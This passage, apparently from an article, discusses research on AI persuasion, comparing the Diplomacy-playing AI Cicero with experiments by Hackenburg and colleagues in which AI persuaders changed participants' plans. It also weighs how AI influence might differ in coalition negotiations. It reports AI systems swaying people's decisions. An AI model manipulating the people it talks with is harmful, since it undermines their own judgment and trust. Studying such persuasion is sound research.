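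Cicero was a poor guide to these results, since it changed people's plans about half as often as other people did. The difference is partly due to newer models, but the listeners' situation also matters. A Diplomacy player knows that anyone offering advice wants to win at everyone else's expense, whereas the participants in these experiments had little reason to suspect a stranger's motives and nothing to bargain over. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced negotiators, who they think might do better than the people they tested, and their persuaders did not already know the listeners. AI might therefore have a smaller advantage in coalition talks, where the parties often know each other and each has something to lose by agreeing.
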